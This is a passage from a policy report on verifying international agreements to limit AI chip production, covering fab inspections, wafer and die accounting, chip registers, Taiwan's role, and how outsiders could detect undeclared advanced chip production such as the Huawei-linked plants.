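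*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) goes further with a draft treaty that would create a technical body to oversee AI hardware. Under Article VI, the body would monitor production from the fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that the body could not track would have to stop making AI chips, which would give its owner a reason to cooperate.

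Inspectors could check a fab's declared capacity by counting its machines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using floor area and the number of lithography machines to estimate a fab's maximum output. If a fab's EUV machines can complete 1.5 million exposures a month and each wafer needs 20, the fab can't start more than 75,000 wafers a month, regardless of the capacity it declares.

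This limit is less useful at SMIC, whose DUV machines can also print older chips that need fewer exposures. It is too loose to catch small violations at any fab, because a fab that reports running at 90% of capacity could secretly use the remaining 10% without exceeding the limit.

Baker would therefore add instruments to the machines or their power supplies to record actual production. Inspectors would also compare the fab's purchases with its declared output. A fab that secretly starts 1,750 extra wafers must obtain 1,750 extra blanks, though it could try to pass them off as test wafers.

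### Checking the building and the chip designs

Nuclear inspectors compare a plant with its declared layout, a procedure called design information verification. The same procedure would help inspectors find secret rooms and undeclared machines in a fab.

Inspectors would also have to check the chips, because the same machines make phone processors and AI processors. TSMC made dies for Sophgo that ended up with Huawei, which shows that a customer can hide a chip's purpose from the fab. Wasil and colleagues suggest taking samples partway through production. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors study the design files and confirm that randomly chosen chips match them.

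Scher and colleagues think AI chips are easy to recognise by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But a packaging plant adds the HBM after the wafer has left the fab, so inspectors at the fab would have to identify AI chips from the die alone, and the treaty would need a precise definition of an AI chip.

Monitoring becomes much harder if a treaty requires chips to contain controls, such as a circuit that reports their location or blocks forbidden uses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list checking that a scanned chip matches its design code as an open research problem. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, find that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during design and manufacture. They recommend combining several, with the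 strictest checks for the most critical chips.

### Inspectors, cameras and the gate

Inspectors can visit from time to time or stay permanently. Baker favours visits at short notice and random times, so that a fab can't prepare. Scher and Thiergart would combine human inspectors with cameras, interviews and stock audits.

Permanent monitoring at the gate would catch chips leaving without a record and undeclared machines coming in. The closest precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Inspectors stationed outside certain missile plants could not enter them, but could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

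Chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles. At 25 to a carrier, 1,750 wafers fill only 70 carriers, so monitors would have to check parcels as well as trucks. They could require all wafers to leave through one exit in sealed, numbered containers and have colleagues at the packaging plant check the seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites.

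### Serial numbers and chain of custody

Once a chip leaves the factory, monitors need to tell it from others of the same model. A printed serial number is easy to copy. Scher and Thiergart prefer a secret cryptographic key inside the chip or a "physical unclonable function", which uses tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes starting with unique identifiers and a register, and adding a chain of custody later. The draft treaty's register would cover every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. States would have 120 days to list the chips' locations, types and identifiers, and would update the list at least every 90 days. They would have to announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the move. Baker would add video surveillance and GPS on the vehicles.

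At the data centre, inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Baker gives a formula for the number they need to check in a year:

n = F × ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Inspectors can detect missing chips by asking to see a random sample of those on the register. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 492,000 AI chips a month in 2026. If 33,000 of one month's chips were missing, inspectors who asked to see 33 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1,000 were missing, they would have to check about 1,130 for the same chance.

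Checking a sample of registered chips can reveal that some are missing from the data centre, but it can't reveal chips that the fab never registered. Even perfect data-centre inspections would therefore depend on an accurate count at the fab.

Inspections can also be faked. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Inspectors should therefore choose which chips to check and verify each one's identity instead of accepting photographs or lists from the owner. IAPS, the research institute that published the paper, notes that such visits take a lot of labour and that the United States has no system for accrediting outside auditors to share the work.

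### How feasible the authors think each step is

Scher and Thiergart rated many of these measures. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) did the same a year later in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*.

| Step | Rating | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs | High | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Inspecting and monitoring fabs | Medium | Not given | Barnett and colleagues |
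| Tracking raw materials and components | Medium | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Giving each chip a verifiable identity | High | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Registering chips' owners and locations | High | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tracking shipments | High | Not given | Barnett and colleagues |
| Checking controls built into new chips | Low | Not given | Barnett and colleagues |
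| Confirming that a fab has shut down | High | Not given | Barnett and colleagues |

The different ratings for fab inspections probably reflect different scales. Scher and Thiergart use "high" to mean that no major technical obstacle remains. They assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. Barnett and colleagues use "medium" for measures that still need significant work before anyone can use them. Both ratings can be right, because the method relies on ordinary cameras but nobody has tried it in a working fab.

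Baker tentatively considers the system as a whole highly reliable. It would have at least five layers of defence against secret stocks of chips and three against tampering, and he thinks some layers could each catch at least 90% of attempted violations. That figure is a judgement based on nuclear experience rather than tests. Scher and colleagues call monitoring existing production "quite feasible".

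This agreement is weaker support than it seems. The 2024 survey, the 2025 ratings and the draft treaty all come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence, and Aaron Scher worked on all three. Koopmanschap and Barten also find production monitoring workable, but they considered only the technology, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

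### What a 1% error could hide

The upper estimate of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in mid-2026 is 175,000 wafers a month, so a 1% error is 1,750 wafers a month. If each wafer provides enough dies for 19 of Nvidia's two-die chips, that is about 33,000 chips a month, or 400,000 a year.

A year of such errors would add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the uncounted chips matched Nvidia's average performance. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents. An error that would be minor in most industrial statistics could therefore hide more computing power than China's leading AI chip company is expected to produce in a year.

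The same percentage error matters much less at SMIC. If SMIC's advanced lines start 40,000 wafers a month, a 1% error is 400 wafers. At 13 H100-equivalents per wafer, those 400 wafers would provide about 5,200 H100-equivalents a month, compared with about 131,000 for the missing TSMC wafers. An agreement with the same percentage error limit for both companies would therefore allow about 25 times as much computing power to go uncounted at TSMC.

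The hidden wafers would be useful only with packaging and memory. Making 400,000 chips a year, with eight HBM stacks each, would require 3.2 million stacks, more than the roughly 2 million that China's CXMT was forecast to make in 2026. The chips would also require about 2,400 CoWoS packaging wafers a month. Someone diverting wafers on this scale would also have to deceive those monitoring memory and packaging, or draw on a stockpile.

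### How accurate the records could be

Counting wafers should be easier than measuring nuclear material. Nuclear plants may hold tonnes of powder and scrap in different forms, so inspectors have to weigh and analyse it. Wafers are separate objects, and a fab has to keep track of each batch to send it to the right machine. In principle the count could be exact:

wafers started = wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + increase in unfinished wafers

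False entries are a bigger danger than miscounting. If a fab scrapped 2% of its wafers but reported 3%, its records would balance and it could divert the other 1% undetected. The draft treaty counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Applying the same rule to scrapped wafers would close this gap.

Unfinished wafers are harder to verify. If each wafer spends four months in the fab, a plant that starts 175,000 a month has about 700,000 in process. A 1% error in that stock is 7,000 wafers, four times as many as a 1% error in monthly starts. Inspectors would do better to follow numbered batches from start to finish than to compare two large estimates of the stock.

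No such system exists, so its error rate is unknown. Inspectors could probably use fab records to count wafers to well within 1% if they could see the scrap and match the batches. Estimates based on floor area, electricity use or revenue are much less accurate.

### Counting wafers, dies or packages

Wafers are the best unit to count when checking whether a fab is hiding production, because every die is made on a wafer and few sites make wafers. But monitors can't use a wafer count to estimate AI chip output unless they also know which design is on each wafer.

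Dies are a closer measure of computing power than wafers, but counting the good ones requires knowing the yield. The main dies of Nvidia's chips take up about 26,000 wafers a month, which have room for 1.7 million dies. If TSMC understated the yield by one percentage point, about 17,000 good dies a month would go unreported, enough for more than 8,000 chips, so inspectors would have to account for the rejected dies as well as the good ones.

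Finished packages are the easiest to identify and track. Each can carry a secure identity, and its HBM helps show what it is for. But a system that started counting at packaging would miss dies that left before then, as Huawei's did.

The most reliable approach is to count at all three points and compare the results. Monitors would record how many wafers of each chip design the fab produces, account for both good and rejected dies after testing, and register each package before it ships. If monitors could make only one count, counting packages would best measure normal AI chip production, but counting wafers would better protect against a determined cheat.

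### Trade secrets and lost production

Chipmakers have good reason to fear inspectors. Accurate die accounts require yields and capacity for each fab, and TSMC publishes neither. Design checks would expose the plans of Nvidia and other customers. An inspector who learned how TSMC arranges and adjusts its machines could help a competitor.

Arms control partly shows how to monitor fabs without exposing their secrets. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could monitor the factory gate without seeing the production line. Wasil and colleagues propose giving inspectors only the access they need to confirm compliance. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral third-party authorities and ways of sharing data that preserve privacy.

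These replies work better for quantities than for designs. A neutral auditor could receive the yield figures and tell governments only whether the totals balance. Confirming that a chip has no hidden features requires much closer inspection, and Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies for confidential verification either don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

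Inspections that interrupt production could also be expensive. The IAEA's yearly stocktaking at a large nuclear plant can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks, and the plant usually shuts down for it. At TSMC's sales rate in the second quarter of 2026, a two-week stop would delay or prevent about $1.6 billion in sales of 3 nm wafers alone. To avoid stopping production, fab inspectors would have to rely on cameras, machine records and samples.

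Paying for the inspectors would be a smaller problem. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year and applies safeguards at more than 700 facilities, far more than the number of advanced fabs.

### Taiwan's place in an agreement

Most of the fabs are in Taiwan, which few governments recognise as a state and which China claims as its territory. China would object to Taiwan signing a monitoring agreement as a separate country, and Taiwan would not let China sign on its behalf.

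Scher and colleagues propose following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI chips and open its fabs to the new inspectorate.

That would solve the signature problem, but not the problem of who controls the inspections. The draft treaty puts a council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, and the council's active decisions need both votes. Moving chipmaking equipment between member states would require the council's consent, and equipment for outsiders would normally be refused. Unless Taiwan got special terms, Beijing could block delivery of TSMC's next EUV machine. The council could also limit annual production of AI chips, which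 would give China a say over the output of TSMC, Taiwan's most important company.

The inspectors' nationality would also matter. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted arms control partly because each could send its own inspectors. Taiwan protects its chip technology from China by law, so it would be unlikely to welcome Chinese officials into Fab 18. China might not trust inspectors chosen by Washington and Taipei. Inspectors from other countries, working under rules approved by Washington and Beijing, seem the most plausible compromise. They could also inspect SMIC, since China would have to open its own fabs in return.

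TSMC's Arizona plants and Intel's fabs would be simpler to monitor, because the United States could require access under its own law. A trial there would show whether inspectors can reconcile a fab's production records without slowing the fab down, but it would cover only a small part of the world's leading-edge production.

### Whether fab owners would cooperate

TSMC has little reason to hide wafers for its own gain. At $25,000 each, 1,750 wafers bring in about $44 million, or 0.3% of its average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Losing access to foreign equipment would cost it far more. A foundry with idle production lines would be more tempted to accept a questionable customer.

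The greater risk is that a government orders a fab to cheat. The Chinese state strongly influences SMIC, and the United States owns part of Intel and could pressure TSMC's plants in Arizona. Inspectors therefore can't treat a company and its government as independent sources.

Fab owners would resist limits on their output more strongly than they would resist having it counted. Barnett and colleagues argue that completely halting production of new AI chips would be simpler to verify, since rivals could use satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a fab had stopped. But TSMC earns most of its revenue from its leading-edge fabs, much of it from chips for phones and other products. If the fabs stayed open to make those chips, inspectors would again have to distinguish AI wafers from the rest.

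### Chips already sold

Monitoring fabs does not cover the chips that have already left them. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, estimate the existing stock at 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attribute another 1.1 million to China in general. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

The draft treaty would deal with hidden chips through its register and searches by national authorities. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding these chips is the part of any agreement most likely to fail, especially if a small number of them is enough to break the rules. Production monitoring would at least stop the hidden stock from growing, and older chips matter less as they wear out and newer ones become much faster. That is a reason to start counting chips before governments agree on any limits.

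### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

The record of nuclear inspections supports careful accounting at declared sites. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did. Like nuclear plants, fabs are large, few in number and useful for civilian purposes, and their owners have secrets to protect.

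Chemical weapons inspections are a closer precedent for monitoring commercial fabs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects private companies that make chemicals with legitimate uses, with closer inspections where the risk is greater. Fab inspectors could likewise concentrate on lines that make large AI dies and spend less time on those that make phone chips.

But chemical inspectors mainly check that a plant isn't making something forbidden. Fab inspectors would have to count a legal product that sells in the millions, and the definition of that product would need updating as designs change. Chips also give off no radiation that could reveal them at a distance, so a lost chip would be very hard to find.

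States have also been reluctant to use the strongest inspection powers. Challenge inspections investigate a suspected violation at short notice. Uppsala University (2026), which proposes an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, warns that governments don't request these inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector. Under its proposal, unusual data would trigger an inspection automatically. The draft treaty relies on its council to approve challenge inspections, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of itself.

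Good monitoring methods also cannot guarantee that an agreement will last. The United States and Russia suspended inspections under the New START nuclear treaty during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia later suspended its participation after invading Ukraine. If one party to a chip agreement did the same, the other would lose track of new production within weeks, while the fabs kept running.

The IAEA's worst failures were at secret facilities. Its older safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed the others. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

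## How to detect undeclared advanced production

Outsiders would probably notice a secret EUV fab years before it made a chip, but they could miss an older fab that had switched to 7 nm production with DUV machines. Extra production at a declared fab would be even harder to see. The best test of outside detection so far is a group of plants linked to Huawei in southern China. Reporters and analysts found the sites within a few years, but no reliable public figure exists for how many advanced wafers they make.

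### What outsiders can observe

| Sign | What it can show | When it appears | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction seen by satellite | Where a new plant is, how big it is and how fast it is growing | Two years or more before the first chips | Fabs for memory or older chips |
| Power and water demand | Whether a plant is running | When the plant starts up | Other factories, data centres, growth in ordinary chips |
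| Equipment sales and servicing | Which production steps a plant can perform, and its maximum output | A year or so before the first chips | Stockpiling, research, replacement of old machines |
| Materials purchases | Roughly how many wafers a plant starts, and whether it uses EUV | Months before finished chips | Stockpiling, test wafers |
| Hiring | What a company intends to make | Up to several years ahead | Ordinary growth |
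| Teardowns of finished chips | The process and often the manufacturer | Only after the chips are on sale | Dies from a stockpile or an unsuspected foundry |

Satellite images can show a large cleanroom but not what it will make. ChinaTechNews' *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026) describes a 12-inch fab for about 55,000 wafers a month, due to start production by December 2027. That is more than most estimates of SMIC's entire 7 nm-class capacity, but the fab will make speciality chips, which normally use older processes. A link to Huawei doesn't establish what a fab will make either. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, reports plans for a Huawei-backed plant in Shenzhen that would make memory instead of processors.

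Power data are less useful for fabs than for data centres. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a data centre's computing power from its electricity use, but a fab's electricity use has no such simple relationship to what it produces. A 7 nm wafer needs more steps, and therefore more energy, than a 28 nm wafer, but a line converted to 7 nm also starts fewer wafers, so the site's total demand may barely change. Power data are better at showing that a supposedly closed fab is still running.

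Equipment sales are more informative, because manufacturers know what they ship and customs offices record what crosses the border. A buyer may store machines or resell them, but service visits and orders for spare parts suggest which ones are in use. Chinese-made machines sold within China don't cross a border, so equipment sales will become less informative if China's fabs switch to domestic DUV machines.

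Hiring can suggest what kind of chip a company plans to make. EqualOcean, a business news site, reported that the Shenzhen memory company SwaySure hired Yukio Sakamoto, a former president of the Japanese memory maker Elpida, soon after SwaySure was founded in 2022. This was good early evidence that SwaySure would make DRAM. But companies can hide their recruiting. According to TrendForce's *China's Tech Bypass Chip Sanctions* (2025), Taiwanese investigators suspected SMIC and another Chinese company of recruiting engineers through local firms that concealed their origins.

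A teardown gives the firmest evidence about a chip's manufacturing process, but it comes later than other evidence and requires outside analysts to obtain a chip. They might never get one if a government kept secretly made chips in its own data centres.

### Why a new EUV fab is hardest to hide

A new EUV fab would produce nearly all of these signs at once. ASML sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year, so it can account for each one, and its engineers maintain them. The fab would also need photoresist and masks made for EUV, which have few other uses.

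Wei estimates that the fab building alone would take two to three years to construct. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to monitoring for new fabs. A country that built its own EUV machines would be the main exception. Satellites could still find its fab, but analysts would lose the supplier's records, which are the best evidence of what is inside.

### The weak point: older fabs converted to 7 nm

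Converting an older fab leaves far fewer traces than building a new one, because the building, the power lines and many of the machines are already there. The immersion DUV machines that can print 7 nm-class chips also print 28 nm chips for cars and household appliances. ASML sells more than a hundred of them in a typical year, and they stay in use for decades. Ordinary chip production also uses the same photoresist and other materials.

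Counting lithography machines can overstate advanced production. In December 2024, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough immersion DUV machines in two Shanghai fabs for 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and finer. Its 7 nm output was only about 20,000. SMIC was short of American machines for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement, and the lack of inspection tools also held back its yield.

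Orders for etching and deposition tools may be a better warning than orders for lithography machines. A fab that claims to make 28 nm chips but buys enough of these tools for repeated patterning deserves a closer look. A fall in its deliveries of older chips would be another clue, since each 7 nm wafer takes more machine time than a 28 nm wafer. Neither sign proves advanced production, because the fab may be replacing worn-out machines or losing customers.

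The large number of ordinary fabs makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose 50 fabs have suitable DUV machines and one of them has secretly converted to advanced production. If a set of signs flags 90% of converted fabs and 10% of ordinary ones, it will flag about five ordinary fabs for every converted one. Analysts would need an inspection or an informant to tell them apart.

Hua Hong's 7 nm line at Fab 6 in China is an example of such a conversion. Reuters learned of the line while it was still in test production, so news of a conversion can get out early. But Hua Hong wasn't breaking an international agreement, and a company that was would have more reason to keep its staff quiet.

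### Extra production at a declared fab

A declared fab could underreport its output without adding a building, and perhaps without adding machines. Satellites would show nothing unusual, and a few per cent more power or water use could have many causes. Public estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity already differ by tens of thousands of wafers a month, so outsiders could not notice another 2,000.

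The best remote evidence of undeclared production would be teardowns and sales figures that reveal more chips than a fab has declared. Stockpiled dies, like the TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend processors, could still mislead analysts. Reliably checking a declared fab's output requires inspectors with access to its records.

### The plants linked to Huawei

Public sources learned of different parts of China's advanced chipmaking at very different speeds.

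| Event | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC starts making 7 nm chips in Shanghai | July 2021 | July 2022, through a teardown of a Bitcoin-mining chip |
| Shenzhen's government founds SwaySure | March 2022 | The same year |
| Construction starts on three plants in Guanlan, Shenzhen | 2022 | Warnings of a hidden Huawei network in 2023; satellite comparison in May 2025 |
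| Huawei-linked plants buy large amounts of foreign equipment | 2023–2024 | October 2024 |
| SMIC acquires little-used equipment from other Chinese fabs | Late 2024 to early 2025 | March 2025 |

The 2023 warnings came from the US chip industry's trade association. *Huawei To Dodge US Sanctions With 'Secret' Network Of Chip Factories*, a repost of Bloomberg's story, says the Commerce Department was already monitoring the situation. By then, the department had blacklisted two companies that the association considered part of the network, including the chipmaker Pengxinwei (PXW). Governments may therefore know more, and earlier, than the dates in the table suggest.

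The Financial Times compared satellite images of Guanlan, in Shenzhen, from 2022 and April 2025, and linked three chip plants there to Huawei. Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* names SwaySure and the equipment maker SiCarrier as the formal owners of two of the plants. The images alone could not connect the plants to Huawei. The newspaper also relied on people familiar with the matter and on visits near the sites, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*.

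TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi* reports that the third plant was supposed to make Huawei's 7 nm phone and AI processors. SwaySure's and SiCarrier's plants were finished in 2024, about two years after work began. Huawei denied any link to the two companies.

The Financial Times attributed one plant to Huawei, but sources told DIGITIMES that it probably belonged to SwaySure. If the sources are right, a plant that looked like a new source of AI processors may make memory instead.

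Trade data showed the scale of the project but not its purpose. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) estimate in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that the Huawei network's spending on foreign chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They put the growth in 2024 at 27%, which implies a total of about $13 billion for 2023 and 2024. A year later, Patel and colleagues said only that Huawei had bought "over $9B of tools", some of them to copy. The later figure may cover fewer companies. Both figures include equipment for memory and other chips, so neither can be converted into a number of 7 nm wafers.

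Insiders gave CSIS the most detailed account of where some of this equipment went. They said the chipmakers SiEn and Pensun and a Huawei fab in Dongguan had bought machines as a precaution against future export controls. SiEn and Pensun had too few customers to use all of theirs. SMIC needed such machines, and by early 2025 it had installed them in its 7 nm fab or had them waiting on site. An analyst who assumed the original buyers still had the equipment would have looked for advanced production in the wrong place.

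Insiders can also be wrong. In February 2025 the Financial Times cited two people who put SMIC's yield on AI chips at about 40%, while CSIS's sources insisted that it was still 20%. CSIS suggests that the higher figure may include chips that work only at reduced performance. For the same number of wafers, an output estimate based on a 40% yield is twice as high as one based on 20%.

The output of Huawei's own plants is still unknown. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues mentioned reports that these plants could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. At the time, however, SMIC was making all of Huawei's high-volume chips. In May 2026, The Next Web still described SMIC as the manufacturer of the Ascend 910C and its successor.

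Later claims have not settled the matter. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel and Nvidia in the dust* repeats an allegation that Huawei effectively controls at least 11 fabs, which Huawei denies. According to an article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?*, no one had independently confirmed the claims about Huawei's memory plant, and many of the technical details came from a single account on X.

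Finding a chip doesn't show how many the factory can make. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. A senior US export control official later doubted that SMIC could make enough of these processors. *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips* (Tom's Hardware) noted, however, that Huawei planned to sell tens of millions of phones.

### How long secret production would take to matter

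One useful benchmark is 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size of the largest AI training clusters in October 2024. At the yield assumed earlier for Huawei's Ascend 950, that much computing power takes about 7,700 wafers. A secret line starting 5,000 wafers a month could start that many in about a month and a half. The wafers would then spend about half a year in the fab and in packaging.

Low yield would delay the project by only a few months. If 10% of the dies worked instead of 35%, the line would need about 27,000 wafers, or five and a half months of production. SMIC's yield on large AI dies was still about 20% in early 2025, three and a half years after it began making 7 nm chips. A company would struggle to make money at such yields, but a government could pay for the waste.

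| Route | Time until volume production | Time until 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| New fab | 3–5 years | About 4–6 years |
| Older fab converted by an experienced manufacturer | About 1 year | 20–24 months |
| Older fab converted by a newcomer to 7 nm | Probably 2 years or more | 3 years or more |
| Extra wafers at a declared fab | Almost none | About 8 months |

The estimate for a new fab uses Wei's figures for construction and ramp-up. The one-year estimate for converting an existing fab is based on TSMC's work at Fab 15B and on SMIC's target for the end of 2025, which relied on newly acquired equipment. Both companies already knew the process they were installing. The estimate for a newcomer is a guess, because no Chinese company other than SMIC has published evidence of volume 7 nm production.

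Memory supply could slow all of these routes. The chips in this example, about 200,000 Ascend 950s, would use up most of the Chinese-made HBM expected in 2026, and other buyers would notice the shortage. But a secret programme could avoid this by drawing on a stockpile or using slower memory.

SMIC's first 7 nm production became public after a year. With the same delay, outsiders who spotted the first installation work would learn of a factory's conversion at about the time volume production began. If they had to wait for a teardown, they would learn of it only after the factory had delivered many chips.

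### Would intelligence be enough without inspections?

Barnett and colleagues are the most optimistic. They think rival states could verify a complete halt to cutting-edge chip production "with ease". But if DUV fabs kept making ordinary chips, a running fab would not be evidence of a violation.

Wasil and colleagues call satellites, customs data and other national intelligence a "valuable starting point", but doubt that they would defeat a determined effort at concealment. Scher and Thiergart expect verification to need some cooperation from the monitored countries. They have more confidence in whistleblowers and interviews. The Huawei case supports this view, because insiders explained movements of equipment that satellites could not have tracked.

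Nuclear agreements have used both approaches. Baker says some treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on satellites, and presumably spies, without inspections. Those treaties covered deployed nuclear weapons, which are easier to recognise from above than a change of process inside a working fab. To find secret nuclear plants, the IAEA relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies, then investigates the suspect sites. The strongest version of that system makes such visits much easier to arrange, and Baker finds no known major failures under it.

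Intelligence alone would probably be enough to catch a new EUV fab, because an agency would have years to find it and could use ASML's records. Catching a DUV conversion would probably take more, since the agency might have less than two years to pick out one fab among many and would still have to prove what that fab was making. A right to visit a suspect fab at short notice would help most with conversions, because inspectors could check the wafers on the line instead of arguing about purchase records.
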